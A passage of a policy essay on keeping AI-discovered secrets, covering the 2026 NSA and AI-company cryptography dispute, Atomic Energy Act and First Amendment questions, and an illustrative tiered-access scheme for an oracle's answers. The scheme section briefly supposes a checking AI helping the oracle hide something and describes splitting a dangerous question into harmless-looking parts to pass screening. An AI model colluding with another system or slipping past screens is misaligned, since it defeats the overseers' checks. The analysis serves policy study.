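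| 2 December | The NSA calls for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and cites discoveries that AI companies disclosed | Confirmed by the NSA |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announce that they found weaknesses separately and told the government | Confirmed by both companies |
| 6 December | The press reports that the NSA wants clearances and a first look at findings | Unnamed sources |
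| 8 December | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down | The NSA's own statement |

The NSA addressed its warning of 2 December to the owners and suppliers of national security systems. Tsai quotes the agency as also pointing out that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. This makes the secret worth more than most software flaws, because a repair protects future messages but not those already intercepted and stored.

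The warning confirmed to every foreign code-breaking agency that a weakness existed, and they could guess from the recommended replacement where to look. The government could hardly have avoided this, because people who run old systems won't rush to replace them without a reason. Silence would have left those users exposed, whereas in the *Progressive* case it would have protected the secret without harming anyone who relied on it.

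The partial disclosure also failed to keep people calm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which bitcoin fell sharply and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. On the same day as the NSA's warning, officials issued another statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptographers could not settle the matter as they had with the lattice attack, because they had nothing to check.

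### Did the NSA order a pause?

In their joint statement, the companies say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and chosen not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures are confirmed, but the statement doesn't mention a pause, and a small group could continue the research with all of them in place.

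The evidence for a pause at OpenAI is decent but indirect. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Citing that report, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, adds that Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know" and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI declined to comment.

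In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

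The NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA could easily have denied making such a request if it had made none, so the reports are probably right about the request, though they may be wrong about how complete the pause was.

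The proposals for the future rest on thinner evidence. According to Reuters's two sources, the NSA is considering three measures:

- People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI code-breaking.
- Companies would limit the ability of their commercial customers to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

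The agency has reportedly shared these ideas with the companies, but Reuters could not find out whether they would become formal rules or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) says the NSA has already directed the restrictions, while Reuters treats them as proposals. Democracy Now! also says they would cut academic researchers off from AI tools for this work.

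VandeHei makes the broadest claim. He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He names no source, and no company has confirmed the claim. If he is right, the cryptography dispute is one part of a larger review system with no published rules.

### Altman's defence and Goldwasser's objection

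Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defended government control of code-breaking research on a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case, so he was not offering the government the same role in other AI research. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*, quotes him as saying that the work will need "a new level of closeness in partnership" between government and companies, partly because the order of events matters.

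He has a point about the order. Users have to replace their encryption before an attack spreads, and a company can't arrange that alone. The government can brief the operators of essential systems, coordinate with allies and choose when to warn everyone else. But it also runs an agency that breaks codes. If that agency saw every discovery first, it would have a reason to keep some for its own use, so the public can't be sure that the government would always choose to warn people.

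Goldwasser supports coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of attacks on systems in use, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Confidence in a cipher comes from repeated failed attempts to break it, so if American laboratories stop trying, users learn less about which systems are safe. Adversaries can still make similar discoveries, because nobody can keep mathematics inside national borders or a few laboratories. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument is the usual one among cryptographers. Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in their joint statement, the day before Altman's podcast appeared.

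Christopher Soghoian, an independent security researcher, put the point more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." GCHQ's experience mostly supports him. So does the 2026 discovery itself, since two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, although their staff and methods are probably more alike than those of an American and a Chinese laboratory. (The companies are withholding the exact dates, so nobody outside can calculate the gap.)

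The case for a pause is stronger if the main danger is theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the American work and use it to make its own progress. A pause would protect a result better than locking it up, because there would be nothing to steal, at least until another laboratory reached it independently.

One of Reuters's sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the lead. The calculation is rough, because the 90-day estimate is for general ability and Chinese models seem to be further behind in computer attack skills. But under any of the current estimates, a year-long pause would be hard to justify unless defenders used the time to replace the vulnerable systems.

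Code-breaking may also require a scarce material. VandeHei's sources said that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If the attack needs a vast amount of computing power, the supply of chips would limit who could use the discovery, though less reliably than the supply of uranium limited who could use a bomb design.

### How does the arrangement compare with the Atomic Energy Act?

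The 2026 arrangement resembles nuclear secrecy in its vocabulary, with its clearances and need-to-know rules. Its legal structure is very different.

| Feature | Atomic Energy Act | In practice by early December 2026 | Reported NSA proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Information falls within a subject defined by statute | A company finds a weakness in widely used cryptography, or fears that it might | Sensitive AI cryptography work, or a significant finding |
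| Legal basis | An act of Congress, with criminal penalties and injunctions | Company decisions, and reportedly a government request | Unclear |
| Who is cleared | People with a government clearance and a need to know | Staff chosen by each company, officials and some outside firms | People with a government clearance |
| Who decides on release | The Department of Energy, jointly with the Defense Department for some military data | The companies, in close consultation with the government | Unclear, but the NSA would see findings first |

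For working researchers, the most important difference is what triggers the restriction. The Atomic Energy Act covers a finding once it exists, and a physicist can usually tell that she is working on weapons. But Chen's reported instruction covers problems that *might* break cryptography, so a researcher has to judge an answer before she has it. Number theorists study factoring for its own sake, so a broad reading of the instruction would put a good deal of ordinary mathematics off limits. A narrow reading would miss the surprising results that turn out to break cryptography.

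The legal basis is the weakest part. Democracy Now! reports that it is unclear what authority the NSA has to impose restrictions, and none of the existing laws suits the purpose well. The executive order on classification does not clearly cover a private company's mathematics. The Invention Secrecy Act applies only when there is a patent application. The Commerce Department, which has historically policed the spread of American cryptography, administers export controls, but these have been much looser for published code since 2000. Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but they think Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency such powers, and the First Amendment would still limit it.

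The government has relied on promises instead. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. When the joint statement appeared, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, reminded the companies of their promises in the accord. A voluntary arrangement can start within days, whereas Congress took most of a year to write the first Atomic Energy Act. But the accord binds only the companies that joined, and any of them could leave. The NSA's voluntary review of papers in the 1980s had the same limits, although it asked authors only to delay or change a paper, never to stop work.

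Clearances would create a new problem with foreign staff. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and one of Reuters's sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. The patent office briefly did something similar to the Israeli inventors in 1987. The Atomic Energy Act's system can exclude most foreigners because the weapons laboratories recruit with that restriction in mind. An AI company that adopted the same rule would lose some of the people best able to find the next weakness, and they could continue their work elsewhere.

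The 2026 findings can stop being secret once users have repaired the flaw they reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Once most other users have done the same, publishing the mathematics would mainly endanger old messages that have already been intercepted. Nobody has announced a publication date or a duty, like the one in the Atomic Energy Act, to keep reviewing whether the findings should stay secret.

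## Which legal conflicts would return if an oracle's answers were classified?

The cryptography arrangement of 2026 rests on promises, so nobody has had to defend it in court. A law that classified an oracle's answers would probably be challenged in court soon after it passed. But Congress may have unknowingly passed a law in 1954 that already classifies an oracle's answers about nuclear weapons.

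### Does the Atomic Energy Act already cover AI?

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model's output explaining how to build a nuclear weapon could well be a communication of Restricted Data, and they rate the chance of liability as high. Restricted Data is born secret whoever produces it, which would include an AI system. It makes little difference that the system learned from public sources, because Judge Warren accepted in the *Progressive* case that a new combination of published facts could be secret.

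The claim about the definition seems right. The prediction about liability is less well supported, because it relies on a preliminary civil order from one district court. To convict a company, prosecutors would have to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and two of those elements are hard to apply when a machine wrote the text.

The first conflict would be over who, if anyone, communicates an oracle's answer. The Atomic Energy Act punishes a person who possesses, has access to or controls Restricted Data and then communicates it. "Person" includes companies but not software, so the defendant would have to be the developer, the operator or the user. A prosecutor could argue that a company running a question-answering service communicates the answers, much as a newspaper communicates what its reporters write. The company could reply that a newspaper's editor reads the article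 first, whereas nobody at the company knew the information before the system composed its answer, and perhaps nobody could have found it in the model.

That defence would weaken once officials showed the company a transcript of its model giving out the secret. The company would then know about the disclosure, and continuing to run the service unchanged would look a lot like a decision to communicate the secret. At that point, the Attorney General could also seek an injunction and avoid a criminal trial.

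A user who passes the oracle's answer on communicates it in the ordinary sense. Someone who only asks faces less legal risk, because acquiring Restricted Data is a separate offence that requires intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

The other awkward element is "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways. Zhang and Henderson suggest that AI companies may have supplied the evidence themselves. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it thought models were substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks than a year earlier. Zhang and Henderson also point out that Warren seemed to infer from the article's danger that the editors had reason to believe it would be used in such a way.

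On this view, the companies that test their models most carefully and publish what they find are the easiest to prosecute, which discourages both testing and publishing. They have a decent defence in the wording of the statute, which requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to do harm. A general warning that models might one day help a weapons programme falls well short of that standard, but a test report describing one specific dangerous answer might meet it.

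Open-weight models raise a further problem. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could themselves be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. For a closed model, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret, because the developer can filter them.

The distinction makes practical sense but fits the statute badly. A filter changes what the model communicates but leaves the information in the weights, where it would still be secret because the Act covers "all data concerning" weapon design. Read literally, the Act would mean that a company's servers held Restricted Data and its engineers needed clearances, possibly without anybody realising. The Energy Department's 1998 rule on privately generated information probably prevents this in practice, because somebody would have to find the secret in the model before the Secretary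 could classify it.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises these questions, most urgently for open models. But in August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House's voluntary review of advanced models would exclude open models.

### Would federal law displace state rules?

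In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI developers liable for certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons their models had helped someone build. The bill covered only new or nonpublic information, so it was narrower in that respect than the Atomic Energy Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so no court had to decide whether it conflicted with federal law.

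Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may leave no room for state law on nuclear information. Under a doctrine called *field preemption*, federal regulation of a subject can be thorough enough to exclude state law. They argue that the Act may do this partly because it contains no savings clause, a provision that preserves state powers.

Section 2021(k) of Title 42, part of the Atomic Energy Act, does preserve state power to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards, although it says only that nothing in its own section limits that power. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court also held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar a state-law award of punitive damages for plutonium contamination. A state law that made developers pay for harm might therefore survive, at least in part. A state rule listing the nuclear answers that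 a model must withhold would be less likely to survive, if only because state officials would need access to Restricted Data to write it.

The Atomic Energy Act also does not block state rules on biological or chemical weapons. New federal action is the larger threat to those rules. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, and notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

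### Is an oracle's answer speech?

Congress might pass a new law that classifies answers by subject, like the "Restricted Answers" clause sketched earlier. The First Amendment would limit such a law only if the answers count as speech or the law restricts what people may do with them.

Mark and Scher consider separately whether the First Amendment protects an AI system's training algorithms, weights and outputs. The algorithms are probably speech, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with one another. The weights probably are not, because they instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to another person. They think courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as a speaker with its own rights, but will probably protect text that a person creates with AI, because the system is then a tool for human speech.

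The comparison with a tool works well when somebody asks a model to draft a campaign leaflet, because that person already has a message and wants help expressing it. It works less well for an oracle. Somebody who asks an oracle whether an encryption system has a weakness has no message yet and is trying to learn the answer. Mark and Scher say that intention is still key, and compare an unintended output to a tree falling in a forest, which is not a speaker just because somebody hears it.

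That leaves the rights of listeners, which Mark and Scher call perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting AI output. They cite Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, who notes that the Supreme Court has protected the speech of foreign propagandists and dead people because living Americans benefit from hearing it. Neither group has rights of its own to assert. The same reasoning might protect an oracle's answers even if the oracle has no rights.

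Judges have only begun to consider whether an AI's output is speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, addressed the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a mother had sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but at that early stage she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

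In August 2025 John Mendez, a federal judge in California, struck down on First Amendment grounds a state law against deceptive election content. One challenger made parody videos with AI, which Mendez treated as speech. The two rulings are easy to reconcile, because a person chose to make and publish the videos, while nobody chose the chatbot's words. An oracle's answer is more like the chatbot's reply until the user decides to publish it, when it becomes more like the videos. A ban on publishing answers would therefore probably be harder to defend in court than a ban on generating them.

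### Banning an answer and licensing a model

Mark and Scher write mainly about two policies, classifying research on how to build AI and licensing the release of models. They think the first would lead to a "classic" prior restraint, such as the order against *The Progressive*. But classifying a paper doesn't by itself restrain anyone. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the *New York Times* printed them, and the restraint began only when the government asked a court to stop publication.

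To get such an order, the government would have to meet Justice Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher doubt it could do this for AI research, because when they wrote in September 2025, nobody had seen AI cause destruction on the scale of a nuclear bomb.

The government might find it easier to persuade a court to suppress an oracle's answers than to suppress AI research. To suppress a training method, a judge has to accept a theory about what future systems will do with it, whereas experts can test an answer and report whether it works. The words "direct" and "immediate" in the constitutional test describe an attack that would disable a city's power grid tonight fairly well, but not a weapon design that needs ten years and a national industry. The test therefore favours secrecy for answers that people can use at once, which are also the answers for which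 secrecy is the main protection.

A licence is different because officials follow a set procedure before a model's release instead of simply forbidding publication. Mark and Scher call it an *administrative* prior restraint. Courts may accept one if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. The export rules in *Bernstein* failed largely because they lacked such safeguards.

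How strictly a court reviews the licence then depends on whether it targets content. A rule about what people say is *content-based*, and the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. *Content-neutral* rules, such as limits on the time or manner of speech, need only meet a lower standard. Mark and Scher think a court might treat some safety tests as neutral because they aim at dangerous conduct, but they admit that a filter for bioweapon instructions would probably be content-based.

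The government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Lower courts have often gone further and treated rules on software as content-neutral. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which a court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of unlawfully exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, although he argued that code was speech.

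*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes a much stricter test. Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one Congress was already considering. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

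| Restriction | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|
| Court order against publishing an answer | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage that will surely follow |
| Licence that depends on what a model can say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| Licence that a court considers content-neutral | An important interest and a rule substantially related to it |
| Order blocking a model under Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk |

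A test like the one in Anthropic's draft protects developers from officials who act on a hunch, and the government has to go to a judge before it can block anything. But the test requires a catastrophe to be "imminent", and by the time officials can prove that, the developer may have released the model and other people may have copied it. The government could not have blocked Morland's article under this test, because any country that used it would still have needed years to build a bomb.

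Withholding one dangerous answer from an oracle interferes with much less speech than withholding the entire model. But a rule that picks out answers by subject is plainly content-based, while a licence for the model might count as content-neutral. A legislature worried mainly about lawsuits could therefore choose to license the model, even though that is the cruder control.

### Why would Congress have to act?

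An agency could not set up such a system on its own. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is such a matter, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. In 2024 the Court also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer, so an inventive interpretation of an old law is less likely to succeed.

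The most tempting old law is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial supplies for national defence. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI, and nobody challenged that order before President Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher still consider the Act too risky a basis for licensing or secrecy, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to restrict access to them.

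Even with a new statute, ordinary procedure would be slow. For an important rule, the White House budget office may take up to 90 days to review the proposal. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final version may need another 90-day review. That is up to 240 days, not counting drafting. Collecting information from companies requires a separate approval, which Mark and Scher say can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268, including the last review.

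In December 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed one, so by the time a rule written for one model took effect, people could already be able to download an equally capable one. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing and secrecy from most of these rulemaking steps. That would solve the delay, but it would also remove the stage at which outsiders can point out that a standard is unclear, and a court can strike down a licensing scheme because its standards are unclear.

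### Vague subject categories

If the new law restricted "all answers concerning methods of disabling essential computer systems", a number theorist who improved a factoring algorithm could not know whether officials would think the law covered her work. If the penalty were prison, she would probably avoid the whole area, and so would many people whose work is harmless. News organisations had the same complaint in 1979, when they asked whether they could describe Hiroshima. The problem would be worse for an oracle, because its answers would cover subjects such as mathematics and biology, where almost anything might turn out to be relevant.

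The best reply is that a broad law can still be clear in the case before the court. Warren ruled that the Atomic Energy Act was not vague as applied to an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, and the Supreme Court gave a similar answer in *Holder* to people who wanted to train terrorist groups. Somebody who asks an oracle for a working attack on the power grid can hardly claim that the law gave no warning.

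An oracle's operator could give better warning than any nuclear official did, by having the system label each answer as restricted or free before the user reads it. The editors of *The Progressive* learned what officials considered secret only after sending them Morland's article. Labels would protect users from breaking the law by accident, provided that users could still rely on them if officials later disagreed. However, every user could also learn from the labels which subjects officials fear, and the labels wouldn't help a mathematician who never used the oracle. The law's vagueness would therefore remain a serious problem mainly for people working without an oracle, so a legislature could remove much of it by applying the law only to labelled answers.

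### The user's right to receive information

An engineer at a water company asks an oracle whether an attacker could take over her treatment plant. If the oracle's operator withholds the answer, the plant may stay vulnerable. She has a stronger claim to the answer than someone who is only curious, because the people who most need a dangerous answer are often trying to protect themselves from the threat it describes.

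She also has a useful precedent in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court objected that people might be afraid to put their names on such a request, even though the government had not banned the propaganda and its foreign senders had no constitutional rights to assert. A rule that makes people identify themselves before they ask an oracle about certain subjects looks quite similar, though the government would say that an oracle's answer, unlike a leaflet, could help someone poison a reservoir.

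The government's best argument is that a right to listen depends on a willing speaker. Mark and Scher cite a 1976 case in which the Court extended protection to "willing speakers and willing listeners alike". Nobody has a constitutional right to read the government's secrets, and the First Amendment can't be used to make a private company answer a question, since it restrains only the government. If the state owned the oracle, or if the company chose not to answer, the engineer would probably lose.

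This gives officials a strong reason to ask companies for voluntary restrictions, as the NSA reportedly did with code-breaking research. The Supreme Court restated in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade a private company to restrict speech, but may not coerce it. A user who suspected coercion would have to find out what officials had told the company, which is difficult when the conversation is secret.

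### A person who reaches the same answer unaided

A law about an oracle's answers could cover only the machine's output, or it could cover the facts themselves, as the Atomic Energy Act does. Under the broader version, our number theorist could break the law by publishing a result she had worked out by hand, because an oracle in another state had found it first. This could happen even though she had signed no agreement and received no secret information. Such a restriction would conflict directly with academic freedom, which Mark and Scher expect courts to protect even if they protect commercial AI research less.

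An answer is equally dangerous whoever finds it. If a researcher's paper shows attackers how to read everybody's bank records, the victims are no safer because she worked without an oracle. An exemption for unaided discovery would also encourage people who leaked an oracle's answer to claim that they had thought of it themselves. Investigators couldn't use an operator's logs to check such a claim if the leaker had run an open-weight model on his own computer.

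Trade secret law offers a possible compromise. It punishes people who steal a secret or break a promise to keep it, but lets anyone who discovers the same thing independently use and publish it. A similar rule for an oracle's answers would bind the operator, its staff and its users, but no one else. The answers would not stay secret as long, but a government that hears of an independent discovery should probably assume that rivals are close to it too.

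The compromise has its own constitutional weakness, because a content-based rule can fail for restricting too little speech as well as too much. If the law lets a mathematician publish the same fact that it forbids an oracle's user to repeat, the user's lawyer will question how dangerous the fact is. The government would have to answer that delaying access to the secret is worthwhile even if the law can't block every route to it. That argument is reasonable, and General Groves believed roughly the same about the bomb, but it may not persuade a judge who wants proof of irreparable damage.

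### Challenging a decision when the reasons are secret

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has been trying since August 2026 to read a set of government rules for AI. An executive order that June gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models. According to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

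Officials finished the White House's AI framework on time but published none of it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models were classified, although the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and on 1 September it sued four federal bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its complaint describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The organisation's own account of the suit, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order's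 text forbids mandatory licensing, but outsiders can't tell how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. More than two dozen groups from the left and the right also asked for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

The government's first response was 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from it except the names of two officials involved. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to produce the key documents.

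Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the White House's letter of 30 October refusing to release the records. The White House withheld the seven-page framework and a seven-page draft executive order, which it cited as the record covering the framework's legal authority. The remaining 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. So officials were already deciding who could have early access, under rules that the cleared partners' competitors could not see.

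Their grounds for refusing are also puzzling. They withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, though the August report had described the framework as unclassified. Either the report was wrong or somebody classified the document later. They wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which is not one of the three official levels of harm (the nearest are "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage"). By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions applied.

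There is a good argument for keeping the benchmarks secret. Developers who knew the test questions could train their models to pass, and a published threshold would reveal to foreign governments which abilities American officials fear most. The argument is much weaker for the procedure, and weaker still for the legal authority, which no adversary could use to build anything. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

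A Freedom of Information Act request can at best get someone a document. To overturn a decision to classify an oracle's answer, someone would have to challenge the decision itself. The user would struggle to do this because she can't show that an answer is harmless without having read it. The operator can read the answer, but it may be reluctant to challenge the decision because it depends on the same officials to approve its next model.

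The Constitution gives some protection to an operator that loses its licence. Mark and Scher explain that due process usually requires notice, an impartial decision-maker and a hearing, which should normally come before the loss. In an emergency the government may act first, as it does when inspectors seize diseased food. Officials could similarly hold an oracle's answer for a few days before having to justify the hold to a judge.

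The hearing would still need somebody to argue the other side. In the *Progressive* case, the magazine's lawyers could read the classified evidence but not discuss it with their clients. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some kinds of spying in secret, can appoint outside lawyers with clearances to argue for privacy and civil liberties. Congress could provide a similar advocate for an oracle's users, who could read the answer and question the officials' reasons, though the user would have to take the result on trust.

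## How might tiered access to an oracle's answers work?

Under tiered access, different groups of people may see different answers, or different amounts of one answer. It falls between publishing everything an oracle produces and keeping it all secret. Nobody has built such a system for a superintelligence. The design described here is only an illustration, drawn mostly from nuclear practice, though AI companies have already tried several of its parts.

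Suppose an engineer at a water company asks an oracle whether an attacker could take over her treatment plant, and the oracle finds that one could. The plant's controller, a small computer that opens valves and adds chemicals to the water, has a flaw that lets an outsider send it commands. About a thousand other plants use the same controller.

### One question, from asking to release

Before the oracle receives the question, software compares it with a guide that lists sensitive subjects. The Department of Energy's classifiers use guides in much the same way to check documents. The software also confirms who the engineer is and where she works. Her question is sensitive, but refusing it would leave the plant vulnerable, so the software flags it and passes it on.

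Question screening is easy to get around. An attacker could split a dangerous question into twenty harmless-looking ones about valves and network settings. A harmless question can also have a dangerous answer, for example when a mathematician asks about prime numbers and the oracle finds a way to break a cipher. The operator therefore has to check answers too, even when the question passed the screen.

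Following the born-secret rule, the oracle writes its answer to an encrypted file, which stays sealed while the system works out who may read it. If the operator seals only the dangerous answers, an engineer who asks about her controller can infer from the delay that it has a weakness, and so can an attacker who asks the same question. Holding every answer on a listed subject for the same two days would prevent this, but would also delay many harmless answers. Thieves may also try to steal the file, and the staff who maintain the machine may be able to open it.

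A second AI system then reads the file and assigns it to a subject category, in this case essential computer systems, much as a nuclear classifier decides whether a report belongs in a Sigma compartment. It also estimates what else a reader would need to cause harm. An attack on the controller takes only a laptop, so this answer gets tighter limits than one that requires rare materials or years of laboratory practice. Mistakes are likely, because a discovery may not resemble anything in the guide, and some answers belong in two categories with separate lists of readers. The check also does little good if the second system has the same blind spots as the oracle or helps it hide something.

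Five people with clearances now read the whole answer. The operator picks them because they understand industrial controllers, which meets the nuclear requirement of need to know. They try the attack on a spare controller in a laboratory, and it works. They have a week to decide what happens next. The deadline matters because nuclear officials, who lose little by waiting, have built up an enormous backlog. One of the five is assigned to argue for release.

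The main danger at this stage comes from the readers. One could sell details of the flaw. Another, with ties to an intelligence agency, might prefer to leave it unrepaired and use it to attack another country's water plants.

The five decide to give different groups different versions:

| Who | How many | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 5 | The whole answer and the test results | After two days |
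| The manufacturer's repair team | 35 | The whole answer | Within the week |
| Staff at plants with the controller, including the engineer | About 4,000 | Advice on disconnecting it from outside networks, then a repair | Advice at once, the repair when it is ready |
| Everyone else | No limit | The whole answer | On the review date |

The closest nuclear precedent is the access permit of the 1950s, which let vetted companies read some secret reactor data for their own business. A partial release fails if readers can work out the missing part. For example, anyone who compares repaired software with the old version can see what changed, and in October 2026 an AI model built attacks on the Firefox browser using published repairs. A reader can also combine two versions of a document that different people censored, as Wellerstein did with a classification guide. The operator should therefore write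 each version once and reuse it.

The system logs the question, everyone who opened the file, every version and the reasons for each decision. Nuclear sites similarly track their Top Secret weapon data item by item. If the flaw turns up for sale, investigators can start with a list of 40 names, but the log can't show whom those people told. The log also lists unrepaired weaknesses, so it needs at least as much protection as the answers.

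Finally, the five set a review date, say 90 days after the repair comes out, when the full answer becomes public unless somebody signs a written reason to keep it closed. Under nuclear law, by contrast, Restricted Data stays secret if officials do nothing. Automatic release prevents a backlog, but it will sometimes make an answer public too early, such as when a few dozen small plants still haven't installed the repair. Officials may also renew every secret out of habit. Automatic release makes no sense for an answer that reveals a danger nobody can repair, such as a new way to make a poison, but it still makes sense to set a fixed date for reconsidering whether to keep that answer secret.

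### How many people can keep the answer secret?

In this example, 40 people know the whole answer for as long as it stays secret. The operator could have sent it to the 4,000 plant staff as well, so they could judge the danger for themselves. Suppose the secret had to last five years. Under the leak formula, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−pNt), where N is the number of people, t is the number of years and p is the yearly leak rate per person. Grimes's estimates of p range from 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.45 × 10⁻⁴.

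For 40 people at the higher rate, pNt is 0.000245 × 40 × 5, or 0.049, which gives a 4.8 per cent chance of a leak.

| People who know the answer | Person-years over five years | Chance of a leak, lower rate | Chance of a leak, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 0.08% | 4.8% |
| 4,000 | 20,000 | 7.9% | 99% |

(Grimes's own version of the formula gives 96 per cent in the worst case.)

An operator who would accept a 5 per cent risk over five years could therefore tell about 2,500 people if the lower rate is right, but only about 40 if the higher one is. The operator should probably plan for the higher rate or worse, because everyone in the inner tier knows exactly what the flaw does. If people leaked at the rate of the known spies at Los Alamos, a group of 40 would have about a 15 per cent chance of a leak over the same five years.

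Keeping a secret for less time reduces the risk of a leak as much as shrinking the group by the same proportion, because the risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. If the manufacturer repairs the controller within six months, the risk for 4,000 people at the higher rate falls from 99 per cent to 39 per cent. For 40 people it falls to about half a per cent.

Staff turnover raises the risk of a leak, since people who leave the group still know the answer. Suppose eight of the 40 leave each year and eight new people replace them. Grimes's corrected formula accounts for the growing number of people who know. After five years the total is 300 person-years instead of 200, and the risk at the higher rate rises to about 7 per cent. An operator should therefore hesitate to rotate its reviewers when an answer must stay secret for a long time.

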